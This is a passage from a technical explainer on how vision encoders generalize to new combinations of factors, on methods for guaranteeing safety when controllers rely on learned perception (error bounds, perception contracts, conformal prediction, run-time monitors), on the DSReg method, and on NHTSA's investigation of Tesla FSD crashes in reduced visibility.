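The proof uses the same widest-margin boundary as the example. If the probabilities must be the same whichever permitted set the engineer uses, every training example must lie at the same distance from the boundary. Changing the lamp then cannot change the classifier's confidence about the tile, so the lamp's direction is parallel to the boundary. Changing the tile always moves the codes by the same amount straight across the boundary. The two directions are therefore at right angles, and their effects add.

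The argument depends mainly on stability, which is a strict requirement. If we move the codes for the dark, dim tile in the first encoder from (−1, −1) to (−1.2, −1), the parts no longer add up exactly. The classifiers still correctly classify whichever combination we leave out, and only the probabilities change slightly. The paper's title is therefore too strong if "generalization" means correct answers alone. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

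The theorem also covers only combinations of values that each appeared in training. If every training lamp was at 50 or 100 units, the theorem does not constrain the codes for a lamp at 200.

A separate result shows that linear classifiers can identify every value in every combination only if the encoder has at least as many codes as there are factors, however many values each factor has. Current encoders have hundreds of codes or more, so this minimum is unlikely to be the main obstacle when there are only a few factors.

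### How closely real encoders fit

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders, using three collections of controlled images. To estimate the part for a value, such as "red", they averaged the centred codes of all images with that value. They then measured the share of variation in the codes that sums of these parts explain (R²). Unlike a probe's R², this one measures how well the factors predict the codes. Before calculating it, they discarded directions that their classifiers did not use and rescaled the rest, so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result.

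The R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trained encoders and between 0.12 and 0.42 for a randomly initialised one. Sums of separate parts therefore explain about half of the relevant variation in the trained encoders. The rest depends on particular combinations of the listed factors or on something not listed.

The angles were closer to what the theory predicts. Directions for different factors had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. A cosine of 0 means a right angle. Directions for the same factor had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.55, so changing one factor moves the codes in a roughly similar direction each time.

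Encoders with more additive codes also did better on new combinations. The researchers fitted linear classifiers on 10 percent of the combinations in each collection and tested them on others. Higher R² went with higher accuracy in all three collections and across many training set sizes. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation between models. Some common cause, such as more training data, may make encoders both more additive and more accurate. Showing that the structure itself helps would require changing it while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

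### Whether disentangling helps

Additive codes at right angles need not be disentangled, because a rotation can mix the factors in every code while preserving the sums and angles. Uselis and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether disentanglement helps with new combinations, and the studies they draw on tested their models on quite different tasks.

Montero and colleagues reported in 2021 that disentanglement did little to help models handle new combinations of familiar factors. They trained variational autoencoders on simple rendered shapes, left out some combinations of factors, and asked the models to reconstruct the missing images. The models managed only the easier cases, whether or not their codes were disentangled. The result was the same when the researchers gave the true factors to the decoder, the part that turns codes into images, so a better encoder could not have fixed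 that failure.

Schott and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a different task, predicting the factors from the image. They compared 17 methods, with and without labels. They tested new combinations of factor values after training on a random 70 percent of all combinations, and they also tested values between or beyond those in training. No method did well. Encouragingly, when a single factor took an unfamiliar value, most of the error was in that factor, and the methods still predicted the others fairly accurately.

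Dittadi and colleagues found a clearer benefit from disentanglement in 2021, using simulated images and real photographs of a robot with a coloured cube. Unlike the other studies, theirs separated two situations. In the first, the encoder had been trained on the full range of simulated conditions, and conditions were new only to the small predictor fitted on its codes. For example, a cube colour might be missing from the predictor's training data. Disentangled codes gave better predictions in this situation. In the second, the conditions were also new to the encoder, such as when it was trained on simulated images and tested on real photographs. Disentanglement then mattered much less, and adding noise to the training images mattered more.

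This difference in design probably explains most of the disagreement. If an encoder has learned to represent colour and position separately, a predictor fitted on red cubes can predict the position of a blue one. But if the encoder was never trained on blue objects, the new colour may affect its position code.

The type of predictor matters too. Suppose an encoder returns p + c and p − c, where p is the cube's position and c its colour, and c is 0 in every image used to fit the predictor. Both codes then equal p in those images. A linear predictor that starts from zero weights learns to average them, which gives the right position for any colour. A decision tree may use only the first code, and its predictions will then be wrong when the colour changes. With the disentangled codes p and c, both predictors work. This may help explain why the trees did better on new plates of cells after ICA.

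## When can a machine safely act on what a perception module reports?

A controller can treat a perception module as a sensor with an unusual kind of error. Textbook sensor models usually add random noise that has the same spread everywhere and averages out over time. The error e of a learned module depends on the true state x, such as a car's position in its lane, and on nuisance factors n, such as glare:

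report = x + e(x, n).

*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) warns that perception errors can be "wildly biased" and can change with the state. Bias is harder to handle than noise because a controller can't remove it by averaging a hundred frames taken in the same glare.

Suppose a car 1.9 m wide drives in a lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.8 m on each side when the car is centred. Wind, bumps and slow steering can push it up to 0.5 m off course even when the controller knows its exact position. If a perception error pushes the car further off course by at most the size of the error, the controller can tolerate an error of 0.3 m. The perception module's error is at most 0.1 m in daylight but can reach 0.4 m in glare. An engineer can therefore guarantee that the car stays in its lane in daylight. The car may well stay in its lane in glare too, since the wind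 won't always push it the wrong way, but the engineer can't guarantee it.

A low average error does not extend the guarantee. If 5 percent of frames have glare, the average error is at most 0.115 m, well below 0.3 m, but the car is still unprotected whenever the sun is low. Benchmark accuracy under changed conditions, the R² for the simulated hopper and the mean squared errors for the robot arm are also averages, so they have the same limitation.

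### Why averages are not enough

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives an extreme example in which an unstable system relies on a perception module that is accurate everywhere in a known range except around one point. The system starts inside the range and its planned path stays inside, but the error around that point drives it out of the range, where nobody has tested the module. Random test images would almost never show the bad point, so the measured average error would be close to zero. But a controller can keep a machine near one point for a long time, so the same error can affect it repeatedly.

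The paper's remedy is to sample the range densely and bound the error at every point. Each added condition multiplies the number of images needed. Ten positions take ten images, ten positions at ten headings take 100, and adding ten lighting conditions makes 1,000.

Tuning a system for the lowest average error can make it more fragile. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that accuracy in the expected conditions trades off against robustness when the sensor's statistics differ from the learned ones. Suppose, for example, that a car estimates its position by combining an estimate from its camera with one from other sensors. The typical error (standard deviation) of the other sensors' estimate is 0.2 m. The camera's is 0.1 m in daylight and 0.4 m in glare, and all the errors are independent and average zero.

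| Weight on camera | Typical error in daylight | Typical error in glare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.09 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.5 | 0.11 m | 0.22 m |

A weight of 0.8 is the most accurate choice for an engineer who has only daylight data. Compared with that weight, equal weights increase the error by 2 cm in daylight but reduce it by 10 cm in glare.

### Error bounds near the training data

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) shows how to keep a machine in the region where its perception module is reliable. The argument is partly circular, since the module is accurate only near its training data, and the machine stays near that data only if the module is accurate. The paper gives conditions under which both hold.

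In simplified form, let r be the machine's distance from the training states, and p the distance it would have if perception were perfect. Perception errors push it further away, by at most Φ times the error e. The error in turn grows with distance from the training states, from a starting value ε at a rate of at most L:

r ≤ p + Φe and e ≤ ε + Lr.

Putting the first inequality into the second gives

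e ≤ (ε + Lp) / (1 − LΦ), provided that LΦ is less than 1.

With ε = 0.05 m, L = 0.4, p = 0.1 m and Φ = 1, the error is at most 0.15 m, which the lane-keeping controller can tolerate. If L were 1, each error could push the car to a place where the next error was at least as large, so the error would have no bound. A designer can lower Φ by using a less sensitive controller, but Dean and colleagues note that the physics of the machine limits how low it can go.

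ε and L apply only to images taken in the same conditions as the training images. A low sun changes the image, so the perception error can be far above ε even when the car is exactly where a training image was taken and r is zero.

A related method puts the error bound directly into the controller. A control barrier function is a quantity that must stay above zero for the machine to be safe, and the controller must slow its fall as it nears zero. For a robot that approaches a wall at distance d, one such rule is to keep the speed below kd. If the module reports a distance d̂ with an error of at most ε, the safe rule is

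speed ≤ k(d̂ − ε).

With k = 0.5 per second, a reported distance of 4 m and an error bound of 1 m, the speed limit is 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a bound could be obtained. In its example, the perception module finds all the training images that differ from the new one by no more than a set amount, and averages the states recorded for them. If there are such neighbours, the error has a bound that holds with high probability. If there are none, the method gives no bound. But the theory assumes that the image depends only on the state. Under a new light, an image from one position could resemble training images from another, and the robot would then have plenty of neighbours but a wrong estimate of distance.

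### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra introduced perception contracts in 2023. A contract M lists, for every true state x, the set of reports that the controller must be able to cope with. It has to meet two conditions:

1. For every state in a chosen safe region and every environment in a stated set, the module's report lies in M(x).
2. Whichever report from M(x) the controller receives, it keeps the machine in the safe region.

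In the lane example, M(x) could contain every position within 0.3 m of x. The module meets this contract in daylight but not in glare.

The contract's main benefit is that it separates two hard problems. The first condition concerns only the module, and the second concerns only the controller and the physics of the car, so engineers can prove the second without analysing a neural network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contains the landing case studies.

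Such a proof is only as strong as the evidence that the module satisfies the contract. If engineers test 3,000 randomly chosen images and find no violation, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one image in 1,000 violates the contract. At 30 frames per second, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a violation every 33 seconds on average. The figure holds only for conditions like those of the test, so engineers have to specify what light and weather the stated set of environments includes, and someone has to check that the car is still in those conditions.

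*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses contracts in reverse, to find all the true states that could have produced a given report. If the module reports that the car is 0.5 m right of centre, and the contract allows an error of up to 0.4 m, the car is between 0.1 and 0.9 m right of centre. A second stage, called a risk heuristic, works from this set rather than from the single reported value.

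*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* uses data to learn a bound on the perception error in each state, then trains a controller together with a certificate that the controller tolerates errors within that bound. The paper tests this method on two simple systems with artificial errors and on one driving task in the CARLA simulator with a real learned perception module. Here too, the bounds cover only conditions that the data represent.

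### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet is an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer version that takes a camera image and returns two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller uses these numbers to steer the aircraft.

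Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested this in a flight simulator. A program chose each run's conditions, such as the aircraft's starting position and direction, and TaxiNet controlled the aircraft for 30 seconds. Tests like these can find failures, but passing them does not show that there are none. Engineers also cannot easily prove anything about the whole system directly, because they would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could take.

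*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids the problem by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each rough category of true state, the table gives the probability of each estimate. For example, when the aircraft is left of the line, the network might report "left" 95 percent of the time and "centre" 5 percent. The size of the table depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so standard software can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line. The paper adds confidence intervals because the probabilities are estimated from a finite number of images.

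The calculation is reliable only if the images used to build the table represent the light and weather in which the aircraft will taxi. It also assumes that successive errors are independent once the state is known, because the table produces each new estimate from the current state alone. Suppose each estimate has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the aircraft strays only after three wrong estimates in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of three wrong estimates in any three consecutive frames is 0.001. If the errors all come from glare that lasts many seconds, that probability is close to 0.1, because one wrong estimate is almost always part of a long run of them. The model would have to include glare in its state to account for this.

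*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* takes a more pessimistic approach. It assumes nothing about the network's accuracy and derives the conditions the network's estimates must meet for the rest of the system to be safe. This derivation needs no assumption about the weather, but someone must still show that the network meets those conditions, which does require one.

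### Monitors that watch for bad conditions

A run-time monitor checks whether the conditions for a guarantee seem to hold while the machine operates. It can count overexposed pixels or compare the camera's readings with those of another sensor. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* uses rules extracted from the network as guards on the network's output. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine can slow down or hand over control to a person.

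With a monitor, the guarantee for the lane-keeping car can hold even when there is glare, provided the monitor detects every harmful case early enough for the car to respond. A car at 30 m/s covers 15 m in half a second, so even a correct alarm half a second before a collision is too late to help. A monitor trained on examples of glare and fog may also miss dust, for the same reasons that the perception module does.

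Making the monitor more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 minutes of driving has dangerous glare, and the monitor detects 95 percent of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 minutes it raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of alarms are real. Drivers will probably learn to ignore the alarms. If the manufacturer raises the alarm threshold to prevent this, the monitor misses more of the glare.

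### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a module's past errors into a margin for its next report, without assuming anything about how the network works. In the basic version, an engineer runs the module on n held-out images whose true values are known and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 percent coverage, the margin is the error in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 images, that is the 90th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th. This proof holds for any module, however bad, though a bad module gets a wide margin.

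The 90 percent is an average over conditions, though. Suppose 90 of the 99 images show daylight, with errors of at most 0.1 m, and nine show glare, with errors of 0.4 m. The 90th smallest error is then the largest daylight error. If that is 0.1 m, the margin covers every daylight image like these but none of the glare images. The 90 percent guarantee still holds on average, but the margin doesn't protect a driver heading into the sun.

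The promise fails when the mixture of conditions changes. On an evening drive with glare in half the frames, the same margin covers only half of the frames. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of conditions, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any one event. Here the share of frames with glare rises from 9 to 50 percent, so the distance is 0.41, and coverage falls by about 41 percentage points.

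Calibrating separately on glare images would give a correct margin of 0.4 m for glare, but the car would then need a monitor to detect which margin applies. Engineers can also reweight the calibration errors if they know how the conditions have changed. Neither method helps with a condition missing from the calibration images. Like the TaxiNet table, the basic guarantee covers one image at a time, whereas a drive contains thousands of frames whose errors tend to occur together.

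### When mixed codes harm the part that acts

These guarantees concern the module's final report, so none of them requires disentangled codes. A report can be accurate even if every code behind it mixes several factors. For example, the rotated codes a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2 each mix log reflectance a with log illumination b, but a controller that reads both can learn to undo the rotation.

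A part that uses only one code has no such remedy. If it treats a′ as reflectance, half of the variance in its reading comes from the lamp. Mixing also matters when a machine has to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. If one code mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, the robot can't plan to change that code without planning to move both objects.

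The problem is worse when there are few examples to learn from. A linear model that reads the cup's position from 100 mixed codes has to learn 100 weights. If the engineer knows which code represents the cup's position, the model only has to learn a scale and an offset.

### How DSReg separates the codes

DSReg (Dependency-Sparsity Regularization) starts from a network that predicts the next image's codes from the current image's codes, with no decoder to reconstruct the image. Zheng and colleagues rely on a theorem from earlier in 2026 about one such method, LeJEPA. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent standard normal variables and that all persist from image to image with the same correlation ρ. If the d codes also have a standard normal distribution, the average squared change in the codes from one image to the next is at least 2(1 − ρ)d, and reaches this minimum only when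 the codes are a rotation of the factors.

That leaves the rotation from a and b to a′ and b′, which no method can detect from the distribution of the codes. DSReg instead uses which pixels each code affects. Zheng and colleagues call the set of pixels that a factor affects its footprint. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the cup's position can affect 20 of them, and the lamp affects all 100. The separate factors then have 120 links to pixels. If a rotation mixes cup and lamp in both codes, each code affects all 100 pixels, and there are 200 links. The rotation with the fewest links therefore separates the factors.

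According to the theorem, this rotation recovers every factor, up to order and sign, under two conditions. First, no two factors may have the same footprint, although one footprint may lie inside another, as the cup's does inside the lamp's. Second, for each pixel, no fixed weighted sum of the effects of the factors that reach it may be zero everywhere, which rules out cancellation.

Both conditions can fail for lighting. The lamp's brightness and the camera's gain (its electronic amplification) each affect every pixel, so they have the same footprint and DSReg cannot separate them. This pair looks like a common exception to Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that identical footprints may not occur in the real world.

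The matte patch violates the second condition. Its pixels depend only on a + b, so reflectance and light have exactly the same effect on them. After the rotation, the patch's pixels depend on a′ alone. If a patch of unknown reflectance fills more than half of the picture and a background of fixed reflectance fills the rest, the mixed codes have fewer links than the true factors, and the rule wrongly selects them. Highlights and shadows on real surfaces would usually break the exact relation, but the paper's analysis of noise shows that the method tolerates less error when the effects of two factors are nearly proportional.

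In practice, nobody knows the effect of each code on each pixel, so DSReg estimates it around anchor images by fitting a linear regression to the images most similar to each anchor. It then searches for the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute effects. This sum is easier to minimise than a count of links, but the theorem covers only the count, and minimising the count can give a different rotation. The method can use an existing trained network because it changes only the rotation.

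### What DSReg improved

Zheng and colleagues compared the same codes before and after the rotation on six tasks that use only a few codes at a time. Three were image edits in different environments, and the others were control with a model fitted to few examples, prediction a few steps ahead, and monitoring for surprising changes. They made the codes for these tests by applying a random rotation to the true factors, so the assumption about LeJEPA held by design.

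DSReg did better on all six tasks and in nearly every run. When a linear readout could use all the codes, the results before and after the rotation matched, as expected. The comparison isolates the effect of mixing on a component that uses few codes, but it does not show that DSReg outperforms a linear map fitted with labels.

Zheng and colleagues also trained encoders from pixels. DSReg was ahead in every run of the three tasks they repeated, and on two sets of rendered scenes it separated the factors about as well as a rotation fitted to the true values. On dSprites, a standard collection of simple shapes, the network only partly met the assumption about rotation, which limited the result. All the images were simulated or rendered, and they have not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

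### Glare, fog and dust on American roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that millions of cars can run. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also added a monitor to recognise poor visibility, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system.

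NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. It closed that stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

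On the same day, NHTSA began an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more incidents that may be related. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this stage as a required step before the regulator can seek a recall. The analysis appears to be still open as of early October 2026, with no public sign of a recall or final finding.

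The documents show a pattern but do not establish its cause. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns", which is weaker than finding a defect. Several failures could explain the crashes. Glare may have removed the vehicle ahead from the image altogether, in which case no encoder could have found it. The image may have contained the vehicle, but the module missed it. The monitor may have detected the problem too late, or the driver may have had too little warning to react.

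In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions its system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its detection and the alert. It asked how many training and test images show fog, glare or dust, and for the monitor's true and false alarms at its chosen threshold. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The answers were due by 12 August.

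Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know when the updated monitor had gone out or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera's raw signal, eliminates the effect of glare.

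Nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and in its letter it asks for the miles driven each month with and without FSD. Calculating the risk in poor visibility would also require the number of miles that FSD drove in glare, fog and dust.
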